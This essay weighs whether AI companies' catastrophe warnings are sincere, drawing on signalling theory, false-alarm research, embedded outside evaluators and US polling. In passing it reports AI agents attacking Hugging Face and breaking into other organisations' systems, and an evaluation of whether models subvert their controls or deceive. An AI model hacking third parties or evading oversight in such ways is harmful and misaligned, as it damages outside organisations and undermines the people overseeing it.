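OpenAI's conduct since 2023 fits the accusation badly. Altman asked the Senate that year to require licences, which might well have kept out new competitors. But OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, and by 2025 Altman was warning senators against strict checks before release. If OpenAI had frightened lawmakers to get licensing, it would have had no obvious reason to abandon that goal when they began to write laws. It might have wanted weak national rules to replace stricter state ones, which would also be a form of capture, but that strategy works best when lawmakers aren't alarmed.

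Fear of AI could favour large companies even if none of them planned it and every warning were honest. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI less transparent and concentrated it in fewer hands.

### Danger as a distraction

In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that people were once again talking about existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers. Her main example was military AI, which is already killing people. She thought companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than mass surveillance, hacking by their own systems or the environmental harm from data centres. The technology critic Paris Marx has similarly argued for years that stories about all-powerful future AI draw attention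 away from the companies that profit from AI now.

Bode (2026), who makes this argument in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, mainly criticises the press rather than the companies. He thinks the press has become obsessed with doomsday and is missing a deadlier problem, which is that regulators no longer protect the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to anyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to inform investors, so the complaint may really be about the lack of an equivalent document for the public.

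The September warnings, though, were about recent events and the near future. Amodei's essay relied heavily on the Hugging Face attack, which had happened two months earlier, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. He thought something much worse might be possible within a year. He also named cyberattacks and serious economic disruption among the risks. Hacking by AI systems was one of his two reasons for writing, so it is difficult to accuse him of distracting people from it.

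Anthropic has also fought publicly over two of the subjects on Shoker's list. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, won most of its case in August, lost before an appeals panel in September and asked the full court to rehear the case. A company that wanted people to forget about military AI would probably have avoided such a public dispute.

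The accusation is stronger when applied to what Amodei left out. His opening list of risks did not mention the environmental impact of data centres, which was becoming a serious political problem for the industry. Shoker was also talking about the companies in general, and other developers have shown less interest in restricting military use. Reading an essay cannot settle whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harm, but researchers can test this with experiments.

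### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) that all three stories were "clearly false". He writes a widely read blog and helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, so he already believed that AI might be catastrophically dangerous. His main arguments were that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

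For the first argument, he used a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Results were roughly similar in the group's previous survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, where between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

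"Just as worried" is a slight exaggeration. If a little over half of the researchers said 10% or more, the typical answer was probably close to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. Alexander also doesn't compare academics with company staff in the same survey. But his argument doesn't depend on the two groups being equally worried. If company marketing departments had invented the fear, thousands of academics with nothing to sell would be unlikely to share so much of it.

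Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain" from raising the company's value. Alexander describes Hinton as having had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google for ten years before resigning in 2023.

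Many of the best-known of these people read the same books, went to the same meetings and worked in the same few organisations, so they did not all reach their views separately. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is not a sales trick, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument rests mainly on documents about Amodei. The earliest is a 62-page transcript of a conversation on October 27, 2013, about the strategy of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei, then a young biophysicist at Stanford, was one of the guests. The transcript shows that he took the subject seriously enough to argue about it at length eight years before he cofounded Anthropic. Taking part does not prove that he expected a catastrophe, because another guest, Holden Karnofsky, had published a long critique of the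 nonprofit the year before.

A podcast from July 2017 is stronger evidence. Amodei was working at OpenAI by then, but it was still a nonprofit with no shares to promote. He said he mainly worked on safety, and he worried that companies would race each other and neglect it. He hoped they could learn to cooperate, which is very close to the second step of his 2026 plan.

Alexander goes too far when he says the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016 and links to a paper he helped write that year. He and his coauthors wrote about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. Amodei's concern came before Anthropic, but he seems to have become more alarmed as the technology improved.

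There is similar evidence for Altman. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At an event later that year, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been half joking, but he evidently saw no conflict between the two beliefs.

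OpenAI's early history also suggests that worrying about safety did not help raise money. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of AI developers might avoid a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, but in it the company's president treated safety as a diversion from fundraising.

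Alexander's third argument, that the plots would be foolish, is the weakest. Warnings do carry risks for a company, since governments may ban or delay the product and lawyers can cite the warning against the company after an accident. AI is also already unpopular, so frightening people further is a strange way to win customers. But executives sometimes follow foolish strategies, and a strategy that is bad for the industry can still help the company that looks most responsible.

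A market can also favour sincere alarm without anyone planning it. People who believe that AI will transform the world, for better or worse, may be more likely to start AI companies and to persuade investors that the work matters. Over time, many of the surviving companies would have leaders who believe in the danger and whose belief has been good for business. Alexander's evidence rules out a conspiracy of people who don't mean what they say, but it is compatible with this explanation.

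### What sincerity leaves open

A company can sincerely believe a warning and still use it for marketing. Amodei may have feared AI since 2013 and still have chosen to publish in September 2026 partly because people were listening. ABC News reports that companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to draw attention to their own safety work, though Coxon had resigned partly to protest their behavior.

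Sincere people can also be wrong. OpenAI seems to have been honestly concerned about GPT-2 in 2019, but it was wrong about how soon the danger would arrive. To judge whether a group of AI agents could take over the internet in 2027, we need evidence from tests and from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, not from what Amodei believed in 2013. Outsiders can examine those tests and incidents whatever they think of him.

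An honest warning also doesn't mean that the speaker should choose the remedy. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to leaving the AI industry to police itself. His objection matters more if Amodei is right about the danger, because a few private companies would then be deciding how much risk everyone else has to accept.

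Outsiders can judge each of Amodei's proposals by whom it binds and who can check it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This arrangement partly answers Legum, who had said it was unclear how such access would work in practice. A general agreement to slow down would be much harder to check, and the companies bound by it are the ones that would gain most by breaking it while their rivals complied.

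## How much a warning from an interested company should count

A company may sincerely believe its warning and still profit from it. How much the warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the company was to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, quantifies this.

### A worked example

Write D for a serious danger and W for a warning. A listener starts with an estimate of the danger, P(D), and needs two more figures: the chance that the company would warn if the danger were real, P(W | D), and the chance that it would warn anyway, P(W | not D). The rule is:

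P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

In words, the chance of danger after a warning is the share of all warnings, true and false, that come with a real danger.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has built something dangerous, which would mean 10 companies out of 100. If companies warn 90% of the time when there is danger and 30% of the time when there is none, 9 of the 10 dangerous companies and 27 of the 90 safe ones will warn. Nine of the 36 warnings are true, so hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%. The table repeats the calculation for companies that warn almost regardless of danger and for companies that have something to lose by warning. All the rates are invented.

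| Type of company | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns fairly freely | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Warns almost regardless | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Pays heavily for warning | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

If a company would warn the public almost regardless of the danger, its warning is very weak evidence that the danger is real. But the warning is no reason to lower the estimate below 10% or to conclude that there is nothing to fear. A self-serving warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when their products were safe than when they were dangerous. That could happen, since a company with a dangerous product might keep quiet to avoid a ban while others used warnings to boast, but anyone who believes this needs separate evidence for it.

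Reassurances work the same way. Suppose a company calls its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 70% of the time when it is dangerous, because customers like to hear it. If the estimated chance of danger starts at 10%, a reassurance lowers it only to about 8%. If the company declines to give one, the estimate rises to 40%, because few companies with a safe product would miss the chance to say so. Anthropic did something like this in May 2026, when it said that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview.

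Evidence that a speaker is sincere is of limited help in judging how close the danger is. Someone who has worried about AI for a decade would probably warn whether or not it was close, much like a company that warns almost regardless of the danger. Dario Amodei's long record makes it unlikely that he invented his fears to sell shares, but the change in his advice is more informative. He did not sign the call for a pause in 2023, but in 2026 he asked for slower progress himself.

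### Cheap talk, costly signals and reputation

Nobody knows the real rates for AI companies, but economists have worked out what should push them up or down. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied messages that cost nothing to send. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver's response to the message affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the messages become less informative as their interests move apart. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the messages convey no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

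Suppose a company knows how large a risk is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the risk, while the company wants a response 10 points stronger. The government can't believe an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But it can believe "low" if that means 0 to 30 and "high" if that means 30 to 100, and it will respond at the middle of the range, with 15 to "low" and 65 to "high". When the risk is exactly 30, the company wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, the government couldn't believe even these two messages.

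If the company instead wants a response 10 points too weak, the dividing line moves to 70, so "high" means 70 to 100. A warning is therefore much more informative from a company that would rather keep people calm than from one that wants them alarmed.

AI companies can have an interest in raising alarm or in reducing it. Amodei wants governments to do more about runaway AI, so a listener should allow for some exaggeration in his general warnings. But a company usually wants less alarm about the products it sells, so exaggeration is harder to suspect when OpenAI discloses that its own agents broke into other organisations' systems.

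Acts can be convincing where words are not. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. If able people find studying easier, a degree can show ability even when the course taught nothing useful. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives the general condition, which is that the net benefit of sending the signal must differ between types of sender. Applied to a company's warning, the condition is:

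net cost to a sincere company < gain from being believed < net cost to an insincere company

The cost is what remains after subtracting whatever the company gains from the act itself, such as avoiding a disaster it really fears. Expense alone is weak evidence that a company is worried, because a billion-dollar advertising campaign about safety would cost a cynical company as much as a worried one and bring both the same publicity.

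A company can also earn trust by being right. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives and can judge the adviser only by their actions. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, so even an untrustworthy adviser has a reason to behave well until they would gain more from deceiving people than from keeping that reputation. A company that has reported minor incidents accurately has therefore earned more trust about minor incidents than about a flaw that would delay its most valuable product, because a dishonest company might report the minor incidents accurately in order to be believed when it lied about such a flaw.

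Most company statements fall between proof and talk that carries no penalty for lying. Kartik (2009) studied this middle ground, where people can lie but face some penalty for it, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Amodei risked mainly embarrassment if his September essay was wrong. Anthropic took a legal risk with every sentence of its prospectus. But investors are much more likely to sue over a danger that a company left out than over one it exaggerated, so a prospectus's reassurances are better evidence than its warnings.

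### False alarms in other hazards

A listener who applied Bayes' rule would trust a source less after a false alarm, because the alarm would raise their estimate of how often it warns for no reason. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz looked for this loss of credibility in laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But the experiments measured fear, and a person can fear a threat less and still take precautions.

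Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that false alarms lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of past warnings that had been false. The comparison used regression, a statistical method that tries to hold other influences constant. Simmons and Sutter found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, so distrust of warnings may not explain the whole effect. They also found that missed warnings did about as much damage as false ones, so forecasters could not save lives simply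 by warning less often.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry wolf effect in a controlled experiment. Students played road managers deciding whether to salt the roads on each of 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students got advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how cautious that advice was. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for the 354 students in the analysis, including a control group that got no advice.

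| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | False alarms among its recommendations | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the advised choices no more often than they would have without the advice. The most cautious aid lost some trust and compliance, as the false-alarm effect predicts. But the least cautious aid got the highest trust rating, even though it missed most of the freezing nights. An AI company that seldom warned anyone might earn undeserved trust in the same way.

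Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more, raising compliance at the 20% setting from 1.11 to 1.20. This might favour warnings that include a probability, such as Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. However, the freezing probabilities came from real forecasting records, and no such records exist for catastrophes on that scale.

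People can also keep heeding warnings after a false alarm. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports interviews with 271 people in two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. Of these, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm. But few of those who said they would stay next time blamed false alarms, and most of them had not left for either hurricane.

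Officials still lost credibility. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow concluded that residents were weighing the storm's strength and path for themselves. They could distrust the governor and still leave because they had other sources of information about the storm.

These studies suggest that false alarms have a moderate effect that builds up over repeated warnings. The residents in Dow's study had experienced one recent false alarm before Hurricane Fran, while the tornado study covered differences that had built up over many warnings.

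### Why AI warnings are harder to judge

LeClerc and Joslyn's students had 60 nights to learn from, but there have been few prominent AI warnings. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Mythos Preview in 2026, companies seldom withheld a model as too dangerous. The warnings about those two models also described different dangers, so if one was wrong, that is only weak evidence against the other.

AI warnings are also harder to check than hurricane warnings. Everyone could see that Hurricane Fran had missed South Carolina, but if no AI catastrophe has happened by 2030, people will still disagree about whether the warnings were false, early or effective. LeClerc mentions earlier research on car warning systems that linked people's tolerance of false alarms to their ability to recognise the cause. An AI company might therefore keep more trust by stating in advance what would count as a false alarm and explaining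 afterwards what happened.

The largest difference is that the company giving the warning also makes the hazard. A forecaster cannot stop a hurricane, but an AI company can stop training its own models. If it carries on, people will reasonably wonder whether it believes its own warning, though it could also be carrying on because it fears a more careless rival. Still, the company has run tests on its models that nobody else has seen, which is a good reason to listen to it. If it then takes effective precautions, it may prevent the harm that would have been the only proof that its warning was right.

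### Acts that cost something

A company that withholds a product gives up revenue, which fits Spence's theory well if the company values avoiding harm more than a cynical one would. But outsiders often can't tell how much revenue it gave up. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, it lost much less by restricting the model than it seemed to. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training probably cost more than publishing an essay, but perhaps not much more than fixing its security would have cost anyway. A listed company could make such sacrifices easier to check by reporting the lost revenue in its financial filings, where a false figure could lead to a lawsuit.

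Resignations are often more convincing, because an employee who leaves unvested shares behind loses money personally. Jacob Coxon did this when he left Anthropic. But listeners should consider how many people could have resigned. If a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of leaving in alarm during a year with no special danger, the chance that at least one leaves is about 63%. If special danger made each employee five times as likely to leave, the chance would exceed 99%. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance of special danger should therefore raise that estimate only to about 15% on learning that at least one person had resigned. Several such resignations would be much stronger evidence if the people decided independently.

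These acts are evidence only of what people believe. Someone has to examine the company's models and records to find out whether a warning is correct.

### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside experts often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in making this argument. The attack nonetheless supports it.

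Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained why the company was giving staff from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so Anthropic would let outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

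In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but covered everything from a slight speed-up to 1.99, much like the broad ranges in Crawford and Sobel's model. Readers learned of the difference between the two versions because an outsider had seen both.

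METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. It also attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. This supports one of the two reasons Amodei gave for his September warning, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely.

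Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Members of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

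If a company can hide facts but cannot lie about them, listeners have reason to assume that the hidden facts are bad for it. That assumption is weaker here, because even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would want to keep its research methods from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its evidence. They had less need to in May, when METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said then that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

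Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He pointed out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. He also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom banks cannot dismiss.

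Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms don't remove the objection about authority. METR's record weakens the objection about ties. METR (2026) had reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. An evaluator that publicly rejects its host's reassurance is doing at least some of what an independent evaluator should do.

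Money could become a larger problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason not to frighten them. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

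OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

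Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of September 12, which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned. The programme may grow, since OpenAI called this a first phase. For now, a favourable report from Transluce would be evidence about OpenAI's tests but would not show that the company as a whole was safe.

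Apollo won one particularly valuable term, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denied it access to something important, Apollo could say so, and readers could give its findings less weight. Without that right, readers might assume that Apollo's report covered everything that mattered, when it covered only what OpenAI chose to show.

Access also doesn't guarantee good work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests would be especially useful where a company has redacted the evidence, because a second team with the same access could check the first team's result without publishing anything secret.

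### Scientists who say the same thing

Distrust of AI companies is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but not to discount a university scientist who reached the same conclusion separately. Suppose a company and a scientist each decide separately whether to warn, and each is three times as likely to do so if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hearing both warnings should raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 50%. A listener who ignores the company entirely should still raise that estimate to 25% after hearing the scientist.

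The calculation changes if the scientist relies on the company. Someone who has only read Anthropic's reports and found them alarming adds little to Anthropic's own warning, so the listener should stay near 25% after hearing both. A scientist who carefully checked the evidence adds more, even if the company supplied it. Funding, former employment and friendship can also make two warnings less independent than they look.

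Many AI scientists fall between these cases. They understand how the systems work and can test released models themselves, but they depend on companies for information about unreleased ones. Their warnings should therefore count as more independent when they concern how existing models behave than when they concern how fast unreleased ones are improving. The same standard applies to scientists who offer reassurance. Yann LeCun, who is one of them, also has an AI company to promote, although he held much the same view before he founded it.

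The hurricane survey suggests that people can judge a message separately from a messenger they doubt. But the Weather Channel relied heavily on government forecasters for storm information, so residents who preferred it to the governor were partly trusting other officials' data. The channel gave them a presenter with no evacuation order to defend and enough detail about the storm to judge the order for themselves.

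## What happened to public trust and public concern

Americans seem to distrust AI companies but still worry about the dangers of AI, much as South Carolina's coastal residents distrusted their governor in 1996 but still worried about the storm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

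At least 47% of adults must be in both groups, since 74 + 73 − 100 = 47. These people distrust those giving the warnings but are concerned about the danger anyway. Some of that concern may be mild, because it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" be a threat, and only 38% were very concerned.

### Sincere but not trusted

A poll for Politico asked more directly about the leaders' motives. The London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

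Half of those polled think AI company leaders mean what they say, about twice the 24% who told Quinnipiac that they had at least some trust in them. The two polls used different methods, but if both figures are roughly right, about a quarter of Americans believe the leaders are sincere and still don't trust them. That is reasonable, since someone can believe that Amodei is frightened of AI and also doubt that he will put safety ahead of profit.

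The 26% may understate how suspicious people are, though, because it covers only the accusation that companies warn of danger to make their AI seem powerful. Someone who thinks the companies want rules that shut out their rivals would not necessarily call the warnings marketing. A leader could also believe a warning and use it to sell AI, so it is awkward to treat sincere belief and marketing as alternatives.

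In the same poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, added these together and concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". "Terrified" is too strong a word for people who see a moderate risk, and without them the total falls from 63% to 37%. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The totals are not enough to tell whether these people think the warnings are marketing.

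It is harder to tell whether trust in the leaders has fallen, because few pollsters had asked about it in the same words before. The closest measure is from Gallup (2026), which found Americans less likely than in earlier years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but that question covers every business that uses AI, not just the companies that build it. Distrust of the developers was already common in June 2025, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. In that survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

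### How concern has changed since 2022

Polls about AI are often one-offs, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable figures over many years are rare. Results also depend heavily on wording. In an October 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. About eight months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely. The two polls used different questions and sampled different groups, so the lower figure doesn't show that fear had halved.

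The most reliable comparisons come from pollsters who repeated their own questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) goes back to 2021, though Pew worded its question differently that year. Readers can also compare Quinnipiac's September release with its earlier ones, including *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

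| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
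| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |

Almost all of the rise in Pew's figure from 37% in 2021 to June's 52% happened between December 2022 and August 2023, and the figure has barely moved since. Some writers have nonetheless described public opinion as souring steadily. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, compared the same two figures and wrote that scepticism was "skyrocketing".

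During those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, Elon Musk and others called for a pause, and the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. Judging by timing alone, the companies' warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT are equally plausible causes of the rise in concern. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, so it is a poor measure of whether people fear a catastrophe.

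If the 2023 warnings had worked like false alarms, concern should have faded as the years passed without a disaster. Gallup's measure of concern did fall from 40% to 31% by 2025, perhaps because of a false-alarm effect or because people had found chatbots useful, but it then rose again. In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. These results are evidence against a strong false-alarm effect across the whole public. A weaker effect could still exist, because AI became far more capable over those three years and, without such an effect, concern might have risen among conservatives too.

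The September warnings did not visibly change how people expect AI to affect their own lives. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September, a difference well within the margin of error. Between those two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned, and Amodei and Altman called for slower progress. People may have become more worried about catastrophe without changing their minds about everyday life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18–21 poll, suggests that some kinds of worry did grow. After a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported an increase in Britain too.

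### The growing political divide

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share who worried was 17 points higher among liberals. Company warnings alone can't easily explain this shift, because both groups could hear them. A likelier reason is that Donald Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax, and his supporters may have adopted his view. Liberals may also have come to associate AI companies with his administration.

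The size of the partisan gap depends on how worried people must be to count as concerned. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. A few days later, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were "very serious".

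Republicans and Democrats are closer on what to do about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre part-run by the Associated Press. About half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats agreed that AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause development.

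### Fear without urgency

Poll results are much less dramatic when pollsters ask how much priority people give to AI. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up over nine in ten of the respondents who held that view.

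There are sensible explanations for this seemingly irrational result. Some people may expect the catastrophe long after the next election, or think voting can't prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without meaning it very seriously. The poll also came before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so the 6% may have risen since.

Many people also don't expect AI to become very capable soon. From March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how AI compared with professionals at various kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years.

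| Type of work | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The public expected almost no progress in science or software over a decade, which fits Todd's finding that ordinary people underestimated AI more than experts did. If people had fully believed the companies' boasts, the figures in the second column should be much higher. So much of the public's fear does not seem to come from an inflated picture of what AI can do, contrary to what the term criti-hype implies. In the poll reported by Android Central, however, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, though the question set no deadline. Many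 people may believe that AI will eventually be immensely powerful but not within ten years, which would also help explain why they fear it without making it a priority.

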